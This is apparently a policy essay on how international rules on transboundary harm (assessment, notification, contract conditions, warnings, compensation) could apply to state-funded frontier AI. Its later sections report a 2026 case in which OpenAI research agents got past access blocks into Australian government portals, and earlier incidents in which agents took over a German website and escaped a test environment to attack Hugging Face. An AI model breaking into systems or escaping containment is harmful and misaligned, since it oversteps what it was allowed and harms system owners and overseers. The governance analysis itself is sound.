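In the early 2000s Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, which forms the border with Argentina, and Argentina sued. In its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess the environmental impact of a planned industrial activity that may do significant harm across a border. The Court based this duty on general international law, so it applies even where no treaty mentions it. However, each state may decide what its assessment contains, and the Court found no duty to consult the people living on the opposite bank. Uruguay had broken a treaty by not informing the joint river commission in time, but Argentina could not prove unlawful pollution, and the only mill that had been built stayed open.

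The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to companies, was one of that mill's lenders. Before approving up to $170 million in loans, it commissioned a study of the two mills' combined effects, including those across the river. A government could commission a similar study of an AI developer's effects on other countries before lending to it.

In 2015 the Court decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River, and Costa Rica had built a road beside it for about 108 kilometres. The Court extended the duty to assess beyond industry to any activity that may do significant harm across a border. A state must first check whether its plan carries such a risk, and needs a full assessment only if it does. The Court found that the dredging carried no such risk but the road did, because soil from such a long construction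 site could wash into the river. Costa Rica had therefore broken the law by building without an assessment, even though Nicaragua never proved that the road did significant harm.

Costa Rica argued that an emergency excused it from assessing the road's impact, because Nicaraguan troops had entered land that both countries claimed. The judges were unconvinced, partly because the road would take years to finish. A government that skipped an assessment because it was racing China would be making a similar argument. The Court left open whether a real emergency could excuse a state, but it is hard to see how work under a two-year contract would qualify.

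The first stage could be very short for most AI contracts. An official buying chatbot licences for a tax office could explain on one page why the purchase adds nothing to the danger abroad. A government that offered cheap computing for training a frontier model would need the full assessment, which should cover how the model could kill people in other countries and how much the public money adds to that danger.

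International law requires this for AI only if the no-harm principle covers AI, and even then the duty would fall on the host state, not on a foreign investor such as Abu Dhabi. Domestic rules do not make up for these limits. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter ordered US agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major actions on other countries, but his order exempted intelligence activities and arms transfers and gave nobody a right to sue.

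The moral case for an assessment does not depend on territory. People who think large benefits can justify a risk to foreigners need an estimate of that risk, and so do people who think a government may expose foreigners only to very small risks. A government that never made an estimate has left people abroad out of its decision.

### Telling the countries at risk

Under the 2001 articles, a state whose assessment shows a risk of significant harm must notify the countries likely to suffer it and give them the technical information. It must wait up to six months for their reply before deciding whether to go ahead. If they ask for talks, it must look for a solution both sides can accept. If the talks fail, it may go ahead provided it takes their interests into account, so the other countries have no veto. Arbitrators rejected such a veto in 1957, when Spain claimed that France needed its consent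 to divert water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees.

In the cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice treated customary law as requiring a state to notify and consult another when an assessment confirms a risk and the two need to discuss precautions. But Costa Rica had made no assessment, so the judges did not decide whether it should have notified Nicaragua. A government that fails to assess a risk can therefore breach its duty to assess without also breaching its duty to notify.

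These rules work better for a river, where harm reaches only the countries that share it, than for a frontier AI model, which could endanger people in every country. Governments faced a similar problem after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada, since a falling satellite can land almost anywhere. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles for nuclear power sources in space. They call on the launching state to publish a safety assessment before each launch and tell the UN Secretary-General how other states can obtain it. The principles are not binding, but they are a better model for AI than notifying 190 countries separately.

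Six months is also a long time in AI, longer by some estimates than American developers' lead over their Chinese competitors. A funding state could avoid most of the delay by giving notice once a year of the largest training runs it expects to support, and again whenever tests revealed a new danger. Other countries could then object while the plans were still easy to change. Under the all-affected principle, people abroad are entitled to at least this much say, and a government would need a very good reason to refuse it.

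### Conditions in the contract

No treaty obliges a government to put safety terms in an AI contract. The best legal argument for them is that due diligence requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it, and a state that pays a developer can use the contract. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights recommend similar terms but are not binding. The moral argument is that someone who pays for dangerous work, and could make it safer by insisting on a precaution, is partly to blame if they don't.

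The United States has used its research money in this way before. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, while officials worked out how to assess such experiments. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a review process replaced it. The pause did not bind laboratories with other funding, and an AI company that earns billions from its customers could likewise turn down a government's terms.

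For AI, a safety condition might require the developer to keep agents off the live internet during tests. A reporting condition would require the developer to tell the government within 72 hours of suspecting that a model had broken into someone else's system. Both conditions should cover the models a company uses in its own research as well as the ones it sells. A stopping condition should specify the test result that halts the work. An outside evaluator should decide whether the model has produced that result, because the company and the officials in charge of the project may both want to continue.

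A Pentagon contract may not give the US government much influence over a company as large as OpenAI. A large loan, public land or a grid connection probably would, so those should carry the strictest conditions.

### Warning other countries in an emergency

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet Union did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments adopted a treaty that requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The 2001 articles contain a similar rule for other hazardous activities, which requires the state to warn others without delay and by the quickest means it has.

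The duty to warn other countries is the one that most plausibly binds states over AI today. It follows from the *Corfu Channel* case, so it does not depend on environmental law. It is also easy to fulfil. Even people who think governments owe foreigners almost no help would usually accept a duty to make a phone call that could save thousands of lives, especially if the government had helped fund the source of the danger.

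The duty to warn other countries applies only to what a government knows or should know, so it does little unless companies have to report to the government first. Each country would also need an office that answers at any hour. The first warning could be incomplete, since an official can tell a foreign hospital to disconnect a system without explaining exactly how an AI agent got into it.

### Promising to pay

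In 1974 Congress passed a resolution making it US policy to pay for injury or damage caused by an accident with the reactor of an American warship. The navy wanted friendly countries to admit its nuclear-powered ships, and their governments wanted to know who would pay if there was an accident. Claimants have to prove that the reactor caused the damage, but they don't have to prove that the crew was careless. The promise does not cover damage that an armed force causes in combat.

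International law does not require a similar promise for AI, since the International Law Commission's 2006 principles on sharing losses are not binding. The moral reason to make one is Robert Nozick's worry about people who take risks they could never pay for. If a state makes the promise in advance, victims also do not have to find a court with jurisdiction over the state that harmed them.

Congress could repeat the 1974 promise for models that the government commissions, and agree to arbitrate disputed claims. It could also set money aside. Five percent of the four $200 million contract ceilings from 2025 would be $40 million, enough to investigate many small breaches but only 0.08 percent of the damage from a $50 billion accident. Neither the fund nor the promise would be worth much after a global catastrophe.

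### Common limits and believable promises

States have a general duty to cooperate in good faith to prevent transboundary harm, but nothing obliges them to agree on limits for AI. In September 2025, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Governments have had places to negotiate. According to Brookings (2026), the G7 leaders met frontier AI executives at Évian in France and the UN convened all 193 of its members in Geneva, within about six weeks in the summer of 2026. In early December, no agreement was in sight.

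The moral reason to negotiate is that a single government can do little about a race. Negotiating is difficult because each side has to believe the other will keep its word. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It recommends that the United States consider such assurances for its own sake, because a rival that feared for its survival might attack before the United States had the technology.

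The simplest assurance is a public promise, which works because breaking it would damage a country's reputation. Patell and Guest warn that a country with overwhelming power might care very little about its reputation, and that a president may disregard a promise that a predecessor made sincerely. They therefore also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that would make the threatening act difficult or impossible, though some of these depend on technology that does not exist yet. They are more hopeful about ordinary conditions, in which rivals are unsure what AI will make possible and what the United States intends, because a modest assurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

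Patell and Guest's paper concerns deliberate attacks. A promise to prevent accidents should be easier to believe, because no government wants its own models to escape. But a promise to stop a dangerous project has the weaknesses they describe, since a government is most tempted to break it when the project is about to succeed. Other countries would have more reason to trust a stopping condition if foreign inspectors could see the test results that trigger it.

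When a government buys from an AI developer, it also affects how other countries see that developer. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, as part of American state power. A Pentagon contract would strengthen that impression, so a government that signs such a contract must do more to reassure other countries.

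### Secrecy and cost

The 2001 articles allow a state to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. This exception could cover the purpose of a defence ministry's AI projects or the trade secrets in a company's test results. The state can leave such information out of an assessment, but it still has to write one.

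Some of the secrets are worth keeping, because a detailed account of how a model helps to design a virus would itself be dangerous. One solution is to let an outside evaluator read everything and publish only its conclusions, as METR has done with Anthropic's risk reports. Countries exposed to the risk would have to trust the evaluator, which is easier if they helped to choose it. A government also doesn't have to hide that a project exists. The War Department, for example, named the companies whose AI it would run on classified networks.

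An assessment costs little compared with the risks that would justify it. In the earlier example, a funder with 0.4 percent of a one-in-a-million risk had a share of the expected loss abroad worth about $31.5 million. A $1 million assessment would pay for itself if it led to precautions that cut the risk by a little over 3 percent, not counting the cost of the precautions. If the chance were one in a billion, the funder's share would be about $31,500, and a one-page check would be enough.

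Delay is the more serious drawback, for patients waiting for a new drug and for a country that fears a rival. But a government can warn other countries and promise to pay them without delaying anything, and it can write an assessment while it negotiates the contract.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Australian systems

On June 18, 2026, a research team at OpenAI asked an internal model, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public products, to look into public spending on medicines. The model first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of documents that the Australian government released in November. Within hours it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister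 Anthony Albanese later said that the agent kept meeting blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". It read program files and settings, obtained a list of other files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for weeks. In an earlier incident that spring, a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The takeover became public only in September. In July, about 700 agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI then searched billions of past test and training runs for similar behaviour, and by August 12 its security staff had recorded the Medicare breach.

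The company waited another 29 days to tell Australia. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. When Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early that month, Altman did not mention the breach. Albanese disclosed it on September 24, Australian time, and announced a taskforce to review it. He called both the delay and the email to a public mailbox unacceptable, and said the government would take advice on whether anyone had committed a crime (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

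Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents had also reached the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI judged the attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare too minor to disclose by its own standards. On October 2 it revealed another breach, in which a model had taken unpublished fire statistics from a parks service in New South Wales (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

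OpenAI apologised on September 29 and accepted that it should have shared its first findings sooner. It had held them back in August because it wanted to give Australia a full account. A week after the apology, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic Tell Australia They Would Welcome Data Breach Rules* (2026) quotes Kwon as saying elected representatives should make more of these decisions, "so we are not making all these decisions". Kwon also said Altman had not known of the breach when he met Marles, although others in the company had.

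### What the United States owed Australia

The breaches were nowhere near a catastrophe. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Marles describes the information as "not particularly sensitive" and says it has since become public. The harm was detectable, since Australia had to close the portal, move the data and pay for an investigation, but a tribunal would be unlikely to find it legally significant.

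A country can also complain that another state violated its sovereignty, which may not require much damage. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem explains that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty by infringing a state's territorial integrity or by interfering with the work of its government. Some governments doubt that international law has a separate rule against this. Only a state can break such a rule, and van Benthem notes that the incidents so far have involved companies. The harder case would be if a government's own defensive AI attacked another country without anyone intending it.

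OpenAI's agent was working for the company's own researchers, and there is no sign that a US official directed it, so the Medicare breach was not an act of the United States. Australia would have to argue that the United States, as host state, had failed to take reasonable care.

That argument depends partly on what officials knew. In April, two months before the breach, OpenAI had demonstrated a cybersecurity model to federal and state officials, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*. Anthropic had also briefed the Trump administration on Mythos, a model that had found thousands of software flaws, as the company confirmed in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). So officials knew such models could break into computers, but it is less clear that they knew a model might do so when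 asked to look up medicine prices.

The US government knew about the Hugging Face attack by July 23 at the latest. Rozen (2026) reported in *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had received a briefing on it by then. A careful government would have asked OpenAI that week whether its agents had broken into anything else, and passed the answer to the countries concerned. OpenAI had the answer for Australia within three weeks. No public evidence shows that the US government asked OpenAI, or that it learned of the Australian breaches before the Australian government did.

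The US government's public response to the Hugging Face attack was limited. Rozen and Alper reported in August that officials were monitoring events and that Trump had talked of possible controls. They also reported that Democrats and some of his conservative supporters blamed the lack of action on his ties to the technology industry. The Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat wrote a joint letter about the limits of AI safeguards and the security of test environments (Ogles and Ramirez, 2026). Albanese complained to Altman about the Australian breaches, and the administration does not seem to have responded to them publicly.

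No public evidence connects OpenAI's Pentagon contracts with the model that entered the Medicare portal, so the funding adds little to a legal claim. But the contracts gave the Pentagon a chance to require prompt reports of incidents abroad, and if it did require them, no report helped Australia.

Australia's best complaint would be that the United States did not generally require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour when they found it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI replaced its research agents' live internet access with stored copies of web pages, and it says its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff. A regulator could have required both of these ordinary precautions before June. The failure was arguably excusable in June but much harder to excuse after July 23, though a tribunal might well disagree.

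The case was minor, but it showed how a warning travels from an AI laboratory to an exposed country. The warning took 84 days. OpenAI itself did not know of the incident for the first 55, so only better monitoring, not a rule requiring companies to report what they discover, would have shortened that period. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have cut the remaining 29 days by nearly four weeks. Australia was also responsible for some of the delay, because the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. A warning about an agent inside a hospital network might have moved faster, but there was no better channel for sending it.

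Australia also had an advantage in getting AI companies' attention that most exposed countries, including Kenya, lack. OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to buy computing power from large Australian data centres that were still awaiting clearance, so they had a reason to send executives to Sydney.

### What exposed states asked for at the UN

Albanese was in New York for the opening of the UN General Assembly when he disclosed the breach. AI had dominated the week, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. On September 21 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, but the United States and China did not join. The Hague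 Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) puts the number at 21 and describes the initiative as a call for stronger international oversight of the most powerful systems.

The next day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

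The declaration shows that the exposed states' worry is no longer confined to researchers, but it came from only about a ninth of the UN's members, and a government could endorse human control without assessing a contract or warning a neighbour. On September 23 Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face made a more specific request, urging the Security Council to support common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. In New York that day, Albanese told Altman that OpenAI had taken far too long to disclose an incident.

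Australia can require companies to report breaches of Australian systems without an international agreement, and its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. But it has no power to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco without the US government's help.
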